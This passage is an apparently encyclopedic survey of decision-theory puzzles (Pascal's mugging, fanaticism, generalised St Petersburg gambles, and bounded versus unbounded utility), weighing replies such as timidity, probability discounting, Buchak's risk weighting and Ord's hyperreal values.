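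Suppose an agent's utility is bounded, but the ceiling is 10^30 units above her current level. A mugger promises her something close to the ceiling, and she gives his promise a probability of 10^−30. Her expected gain is nearly 1 unit, about a million times the cost, so she pays. Menger's game has a finite value for her, yet she behaves much like a fanatic. Menger's theorem requires a finite ceiling but does not determine its height, so the theorem alone is not enough to prevent Pascal's mugging.

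An upper bound on utility also doesn't help against Yudkowsky's original mugger, who threatens a loss. Resisting him requires a lower bound that is close enough to the present level of utility.

### Disbelieving larger promises more

Someone might keep an unbounded utility function and answer the mugger by becoming more sceptical as the promised reward grows. In the example, the agent always refuses if her credence in a reward of R units never exceeds 10^−6/R. If the promised reward is a thousand times larger, this limit is a thousand times smaller.

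The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for scepticism of this sort in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Few people can decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so a random stranger's claim to have such power deserves less credence the larger the number. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made the related argument in 2011 that reasonable prior beliefs make extraordinary claims extraordinarily improbable.

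Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that Hanson's penalty is too strong, because it would require people to reject any theory on which they can affect vast numbers of others, even when observations overwhelmingly support the theory. A more common way of assigning credence favours hypotheses with short descriptions, but this does not penalise large numbers steeply enough, because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write. Peter de Blanc proved a general result in 2007 about agents that give some credence to every computable hypothesis that fits their data, where that credence cannot shrink faster than every computable function. If these agents' utility grows without limit at a computable rate, the expected utility of every action is undefined, so they cannot compare paying the mugger with refusing.

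A rule for doubting muggers would also fail to answer fanaticism, which concerns prospects whose probabilities are given. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, replaces the mugger with a reliable expert, who says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25. But if the estimate has a margin of error of only 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A person could therefore reasonably hesitate to donate even if fanaticism is true. Kowalczyk uses this to explain why particular fanatical choices feel wrong. This is a better explanation than distrust of strangers, but it does not apply to an agent who knows the probability exactly.

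Other defenders of fanaticism treat the mugging as a problem about strategy. A contributor to the forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* notes that the mugger chooses his words to get what he wants. The contributor suspects that a richer rule for dealing with such people would let an expected value maximiser refuse, but admits they have no concrete proposal.

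### Without expected utility

Some alternatives to expected utility theory also lead to fanaticism if utility is unbounded. In Buchak's theory, for example, a risk function r converts probabilities into weights, and a chance p of a prize y is worth r(p)u(y) if getting nothing has utility 0. Beckstead and Thomas observe that r(p) is positive whenever p is. If u has no upper limit, a large enough prize can therefore outweigh any sure good, as in expected utility theory.

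They also use fanaticism to construct a gamble like Menger's without a utility function. The construction starts with any payoff x₀. By fanaticism, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. There is then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on, with each x_n chosen so that a 1/2^n chance of it is better than x_{n−1} for sure. The generalised St Petersburg gamble pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and so on. For an agent who values dollars linearly and starts from 1 dollar, the first four prizes could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 dollars.

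For any whole number n, a ticket that pays x_n whenever the gamble does, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting x_{n−1} for certain. The gamble never turns out worse than this ticket, so by statewise dominance it is at least as good. By transitivity, the gamble is better than x_{n−1}. Since this holds for every n, the gamble is better than every prize it can pay.

The argument does not rely on infinite sums, Independence or continuity. A fanatic who accepts transitivity and statewise dominance must therefore reject prospect-outcome dominance, as Lin did in Russell and Isaacs's story. For this reason, Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* calls fanaticism "the real culprit" behind the St Petersburg paradox.

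Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, published a related proof in a 2022 online post, *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. It starts from an endless series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, …, where X₁ is better than X₀. For each later outcome, an even chance of it, with X₀ otherwise, is better than the previous outcome for certain. Let G pay X₁ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, and so on. Then replace every X_n in G with an even chance of X_{n+1} or X₀. Each replacement is an improvement, and collecting the probabilities gives a new gamble H:

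G = ½X₁ + ¼X₂ + ⅛X₃ + …

H = ½X₀ + ¼X₂ + ⅛X₃ + …

H should be better than G, because it improves every part of G. But H is also G with X₁ replaced by the worse outcome X₀, so H should be worse than G.

Christiano's proof needs a premise close to Countable Independence, which is stronger than anything Beckstead and Thomas assume, and Limitedness forbids his endless series. But his proof yields a contradiction, whereas Beckstead and Thomas's yields only a strange gamble. His proof also uses only even chances at each step, so psychological findings that people judge tiny probabilities badly cannot explain it away.

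### From finite prizes to infinite ones

Fanaticism about finite prizes also leads to Pascal's wager. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure finite payoff x and a tiny probability p of an infinite payoff. Fanaticism implies that some finite payoff y is so large that a probability p of y is better than a sure x. Since an infinite payoff is better than y, a probability p of the infinite payoff is better than a probability p of y by statewise dominance, and so better than a sure x by transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas use "infinity obsession" for the resulting view that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any sure finite payoff.

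The two attitudes differ in how they respond to evidence. A fanatic loses interest in a given finite prize once its probability falls far enough, but an infinity-obsessed agent never loses interest in an infinite prize unless its probability reaches exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and correctly believe, with near certainty, that infinite value is unattainable. They can build a finite utopia or search for an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they grow more confident that it will fail.

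The consequences today might be less dramatic, because whatever helps humanity flourish for a long time may also be the best way to reach an infinite payoff, if one is possible. But the reasons for ordinary choices would still change. The main reason to quit smoking might be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, with avoiding lung cancer only a minor reason.

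Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts this consequence. He describes a donor who can spend 2,000 dollars either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into a form of computing that has a probability as low as 1 in 10^100 of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He concludes that funding the research is better. The verdict looks absurd, but he replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

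### Do infinite gambles discredit finite verdicts?

Distrust of intuition is a reasonable answer to someone who merely finds fanaticism incredible, but not to Beckstead and Thomas's generalised gamble, which relies on dominance principles. The best reply to the gamble is that infinite cases are peculiar in many fields, and their peculiarities don't discredit what we believe about finite cases. The online essay *Why I'm a fanatic* bluntly attributes the paradoxes to the mathematics of infinity. Kowalczyk develops this reply in defending a rescue-based argument for fanaticism.

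In his example, a captain can save one person on a small island for certain, or try to reach four people on a large island with a 1/3 chance of success. Suppose she doesn't know which of the five people is where. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 3/15 chance of being saved, while heading for the large one gives each a 4/15 chance, so the large island is better for everyone. Learning who is where should make no difference, so the large island is still better when she knows. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching it, the same reasoning favours the large island whenever pm is greater than n. However small p is, the large island is better if m is large enough.

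With infinitely many people in danger, the premises contradict each other. We can imagine the people in a row. One plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. A second plan has the same probabilities but saves only the second person, only the third and fourth, only the fifth through eighth, and so on. The first person is certain to be saved under the first plan and certain to die under the second. Everyone else is twice as likely to survive under the first plan, so it is better for each person. But both plans have the same probability of saving any given number of people, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who is saved. The expected number of survivors is infinite under both plans, like the expected payoff in the St Petersburg game.

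Kowalczyk compares the puzzle with one of Galileo's. The square numbers can be paired one to one with the whole numbers, which suggests there are equally many of each. But the squares are only some of the whole numbers, which suggests there are fewer squares. Nobody concludes from this that counting is unreliable for collections of three or five things. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may have no single correct extension to infinite cases, and that every acceptable extension ranks finite rescues the same way.

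The comparison shows that a paradox about infinite gambles doesn't by itself refute a verdict about finite ones. Tarsney, who does not endorse fanaticism, also cites a proof by Zachary Goodsell that a consistent decision theory can allow unbounded utility and keep many of the usual principles, though not the infinite version of Independence, so the fanatic's position is not incoherent. But Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, thinks we should take infinite cases seriously, because principles that fail in them may have been mistaken all along. He adds that one of Wilkinson's own arguments for fanaticism relies on infinite cases. A defender who relies on one can hardly dismiss other infinite cases as mathematical curiosities.

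A further difficulty with the comparison to Galileo is that a fanatic, unlike someone counting three stones, has to worry about a tiny chance of facing an infinite case. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given a slightly stronger dominance principle, any positive chance of facing a generalised St Petersburg gamble is better for her than any finite payoff. Unless she is certain that no such gamble will ever arise, the infinite cases affect her ordinary decisions too, and she cannot leave them unresolved while trusting her finite verdicts.

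## What a bound costs, and the alternatives to it

A ceiling on utility keeps an agent from chasing long shots, but it can also make her refuse very good bargains. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story. God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers him a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

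Each trade looks excellent, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, and a fanatic accepts this. Anyone who rejects it must either give up transitivity or deny that every trade is an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call the second option timidity, the view that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.

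In expected utility theory, timidity and an upper bound on utility are equivalent. Suppose x happy years have utility u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/10^8), which rises almost in proportion to x at first and then levels off below 1. An agent with this function accepts the first nine trades, which give her a 99.1 per cent chance of a billion years. A billion years already has a utility of 0.99995, so the tenth trade could add at most 0.00005. It would also reduce her chance by 0.1 per cent, so she refuses it. She would still refuse if the devil offered 10^80 years instead of 10^10.

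A billion years may be so much to lose that even a 0.1 per cent risk matters, so Beckstead and Thomas also give a case in which the possible loss is small and unlikely. A raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes the rescue mechanism so that it saves 10,000, except that one rescue in a hundred partly fails and saves 999. Each further change multiplies the successful rescue by ten and takes one more life from the partial failure. After 1,000 changes the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and a partial failure saves nobody. An agent who thinks that no number of lives makes up for the drop from 10 to 9.9 per cent must reject at least one of these changes. At that step she lets a 0.1 per cent chance of losing one life outweigh a 9.9 per cent chance of saving ten times as many.

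### One second of misery

A bound also affects choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas compare two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

With the function above, 10^10 years have a utility of 1 − exp(−100), which is about 4 × 10^−44 short of the ceiling, so the extra years in B can add no more than that. One second of happy life, starting from nothing, adds about 3 × 10^−16. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, the extra second of misery in B matters nearly 10^28 times as much as the extra years, and the agent chooses A.

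She would choose A even if the coin had only a 1 in 10^27 chance of landing tails. A tiny chance of one more second of misery would then outweigh an almost certain gain of nearly 10^80 years, even though a bound is supposed to stop tiny probabilities from determining an agent's choices.

One reply is that extra years of life eventually stop adding value. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of this view in 1973, arguing that a person who lived for ever would eventually exhaust whatever made life worth living. The view is plausible for a single life, although Beckstead and Thomas doubt it. It is much less plausible for saving lives, since the billionth person rescued has as much to gain as the first.

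Another reply is that utility need not measure goodness. An agent may think that 10^80 years are 10^70 times as good as 10^10 and still give them almost the same utility, because she is unwilling to take risks for the difference. She avoids the strange claim that the two are almost equally good, but she still makes the strange choice to refuse even a small risk for the extra years. This reply also requires a measure of goodness that does not come from choices under risk. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses John Broome's suggestion that two gains count as equally good when they balance in decisions between uncertain prospects. If he is right, a bound on utility is also a bound on goodness.

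Neither reply does much to defend a lower bound, which an agent needs to resist threats like the one in Yudkowsky's version of Pascal's mugging. Kosonen compares two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads produces a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads produces far more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If the smaller number of unhappy lives already brings utility close to its lower bound, the extra lollipop can make the second gamble better.

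### Lives in other galaxies

How close utility is to its ceiling may depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose x good lives have utility 1 − exp(−x/10^12), and a fair coin settled long ago whether a remote galaxy would contain 10^14 good lives or none. We don't know the result, and we can fund one of two projects:

- The large project creates 10^26 good lives here if the galaxy is inhabited.
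- The small project has a probability of 10^−13 of creating 10^14 good lives here, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty.

The large project would create a trillion times as many lives, with a probability five trillion times as high. But if the galaxy is inhabited, utility is already within 4 × 10^−44 of the ceiling, so the large project adds only about 2 × 10^−44 to expected utility. The small project adds about 10^−13, so the agent funds it. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory implies a choice like this in some case, if lives in remote places count as much as lives nearby.

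Defenders of bounded utility can answer that some dependence on distant events is unavoidable. Kosonen presents an argument for this from Jeffrey Russell's work. A St Petersburg game pays 2, 4, 8, … happy lives, and a worse game pays 1, 3, 7, … with the same probabilities. Replacing the worse game with the better one should be an improvement both here and in a distant galaxy. But the outcomes can be correlated so that a penny toss decides which of the two worse games pays one life, while the other pays one less than twice the St Petersburg prize. Together they pay exactly twice that prize, as two St Petersburg games with the same result would, so replacing both worse games with better ones doesn't change the total.

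So even someone with unbounded values must accept that distant events sometimes matter, unless she denies that better chances of better outcomes make a prospect better. The objection to a bound therefore has to be about how much distant events matter in ordinary finite cases, and the example of the two projects still supports that objection.

The past can have the same influence, and it can lead a bounded agent to bet on a long shot. In Beckstead and Thomas's Lingering Doubt case, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but their historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide its horrors. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true. The other policy, the long shot, gives a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the records are false.

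If the past was good, utility is already near its ceiling, and helping everyone might add only 10^−12. Helping a few people might add 10^−4 if the past was bad. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the evidence of a good past is forged, helping a few people in the bad case adds 10^−10 to expected utility, a hundred times as much as helping everyone in the good case.

### Better for no one and worse for some

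Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, and that sum has no obvious limit. A utilitarian who wants bounded utility must therefore convert the total W into utility with a function that levels off, such as f(W) = 1 − exp(−W/10). Kosonen proves that this conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

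Suppose Alice can have a well-being of 10 for certain, or toss a coin for 40 on heads and 5 on tails. The gamble is better for her if she is neutral about risk, since its average is 22.5. It is also better for her if her own attitude to risk follows f, since the expected value of f is 0.69 for the gamble and 0.63 for the sure option.

Now add other people, whose total well-being is 100 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever Alice chooses. On heads, the gamble raises the total from 110 to 140, which increases f by less than 0.00002. On tails, it lowers the total from 10 to 5, which reduces f by about 0.24. The theory therefore recommends the sure option, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

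Giving Alice a different attitude to risk does not help if utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Consider an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of well-being. If taking this bet were at least as good as refusing it at every level of total well-being, each further gain would add at least as much utility as the last, and utility would have no ceiling. If refusing were at least as good at every level, utility would have no floor. So the theory must rank the bet above refusal at some levels and below it at others. Since the total depends on how well off other people are, the theory will sometimes rank the option that is better for Alice as the worse one, whichever option that is.

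A utilitarian who accepts the bound has to give up Ex Ante Pareto. That is a serious loss, because utilitarians often use it to argue against egalitarians and others who care about how well-being is distributed. Rejecting total utilitarianism does not by itself avoid the problem. Kosonen notes that it arises in the same way for critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's well-being before adding up the total. It also arises for average utilitarianism and many other theories if individual utilities are unbounded.

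### A Snickers bar and a very long life

The philosopher Vann McGee objected to bounded utility on grounds of prudence. He argued in 1999 that if utility has a ceiling, there must be some future date from which we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness in exchange for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find that preference weird, but note that the argument assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds, which need not be true of a bounded function. If utility depends only on total happy time, for example, the minute spent eating the bar and the thousand years count toward the same total, so the thousand years always add more utility.

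Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's case of Methuselah does not depend on McGee's assumption. For any positive probability p, there is some large number of extra years such that Methuselah prefers a chance p of living that many to receiving one dollar for certain. No bounded utility function can represent this preference, and the same is true of fanaticism in general.

Methuselah's preferences seem reasonable to Russell and Isaacs, who find versions about saving large numbers of people even more compelling. But they recognise that, unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar, someone can build a Menger-style gamble for which Methuselah would stake any finite lifespan, and he could then lose money as Lin did. His case is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires a bound, but not a reason to criticise an agent who happens to have one.

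### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who raised the original problem, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. An agent who does this can keep unbounded utility. The Comte de Buffon later set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within a day, a risk such men ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, who defended the approach in 2019, suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion and allowed the figure to vary from person to person. If the St Petersburg prizes are worth 2^n units of utility, an agent using these thresholds counts only the first 13, 17 or 50 tosses, and the game is worth about that many units.

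Nicholas Smith gave a more principled argument in 2014. He reasoned that no norm can demand infinite precision, so in every decision there is some probability so small that an agent may ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this permits the agent to ignore it but does not require her to. An agent who chooses to be precise could still pay a fortune for Menger's game without breaking Smith's rule.

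The rule also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. A shuffled deck of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, each with a probability below all the proposed thresholds, yet one of them is certain to occur. An even chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different lives, each very improbable, so an agent who ignores them all sees no value in the offer.

Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with a version they call tail discounting. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. But any threshold creates a sharp cutoff. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life, however close the two probabilities are. The rule also does not prevent fanaticism just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any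 sure finite good, a 0.000011 chance of some larger finite prize is still better. A vague threshold might make the cutoff less sharp, but it would not explain why bets below it are so much worse than bets above it.

This approach gives up ordinary Independence. Suppose an agent uses Buffon's threshold and prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a huge prize to a sure 10 dollars. If she is instead offered a 1 in 20 chance of getting whichever option she picks, the chance of the huge prize falls to 1 in 20,000, which she ignores, so she picks the 10 dollars. This reversal exposes her to sure losses, which Kosonen considers one of the hardest problems for the approach.

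Ignoring small probabilities violates Ex Ante Pareto too. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air and excites a large crowd. Each person's risk of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to ignore, so firing the gun counts as better for every individual, even though it will probably injure one of them for a few seconds' excitement. Kosonen concludes that Ex Ante Pareto does not favour a bound over discounting.

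### Weighting probabilities

Buchak's theory also gives up ordinary Independence, but it shrinks small probabilities instead of ignoring them. One risk function she discusses is r(p) = p², which gives a 1/8 chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, a weight of 1/64. In a prospect with several prizes, the weight of each prize is

r(chance of at least that prize) − r(chance of a better prize).

In the St Petersburg game, the chance of reaching toss n is 1/2^(n−1) and the chance of going beyond it is 1/2^n. The weight of the nth prize is therefore 1/4^(n−1) − 1/4^n, or 3/4^n. If the prizes are worth 2^n units of utility, the game is worth 3 units. But prizes worth 4^n units exactly cancel the smaller weights:

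| First head on toss | Probability | Weight | Contribution of a prize worth 2^n | Contribution of a prize worth 4^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/64 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3/256 | 0.1875 | 3 |
| All tosses | 1 | 1 | 3 | infinite |

This repeats Menger's reply to Bernoulli, with larger prizes now making up for smaller weights. The same construction works for any risk function that always gives a larger probability a larger weight, because every prize then has a positive weight.

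Buchak recognises the problem and considers giving sufficiently small probabilities no weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a commitment of her view, while Beckstead and Thomas describe it as a suggestion she does not endorse. Either way, this change turns risk weighting into a form of discounting, with the same difficulty of where to set the threshold. Without the change, her theory needs bounded utility as much as expected utility theory does.

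### Finer infinite values

Some philosophers keep both unbounded utility and ordinary probabilities, and try to find a better way to evaluate the infinite sums. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) argues that decision theorists were too quick to adopt bounded utility to solve a technical problem that has a technical solution. If every infinite expectation has the same value, ∞, a St Petersburg game is worth no more than a one-half chance of playing it. Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite values and obey much of ordinary arithmetic.

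Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. Ord takes the value of an infinite sum to be the hyperreal that its sequence of running totals represents. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so that sum equals ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

For the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible utilities 1, 2, 3, 4, … in order and adds up each one's contribution to the expectation. Only 2, 4, 8 and the higher powers of two contribute, and each adds 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which represent the logarithm of ω to base 2, rounded down. This value is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a one-half chance of playing is worth exactly half as much as the game itself.

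The method's answer depends on the order in which the contributions are added. Adding the same contributions toss by toss would give ω instead. Ord acknowledges that the method also does not guarantee that doubling every prize doubles a game's value. In the St Petersburg game, doubling the prizes gives two units less than twice the original value. He proposes a repair that adds the contributions by probability, from the worst outcomes to the best, but has not fully developed it.

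The continuity axiom must also be dropped, or at least changed. If an eternity in heaven is worth ω, any ordinary positive chance of heaven is better than the certainty of playing a St Petersburg game, so no such chance is exactly as good as the game. Ord is willing to drop the axiom or to allow infinitely small probabilities in it.

A harder problem is Russell and Isaacs's argument that no sure outcome could be worth exactly as much as a St Petersburg game, which also applies to hyperreal values. Suppose some sure outcome is worth the logarithm of ω, rounded down, which is still infinite. Under Ord's theory, an agent is indifferent between keeping that outcome and trading it for a ticket to the game. But the ticket is certain to pay only a finite amount, so she is certain to regret the trade.

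Ord concedes this. He considers denying that any sure outcome has one of these smaller infinite values, but such values arise naturally for endless futures in which good moments become steadily rarer. His best guess is that we should abandon, in infinite cases, the principle that a prospect is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. Prospect-outcome dominance and Countable Independence then both fail.

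Hyperreal values therefore let us compare gambles with infinite expectations, but they do not help Lin. Her unplayed ticket now has a definite infinite value, which is still greater than any result the other ticket could have, so she still loses 50 dollars. Ord offers a more precise theory to people who already think her loss is no sign of irrationality, but gives those who disagree no new reason to change their minds.

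Ord also accepts that, on his theory, any ordinary positive chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than every finite good. He doubts that the solution is to value such prospects differently, and looks instead to limits on what morality can demand. A person might then be free to refuse such a gamble while admitting that it would be better to take it.
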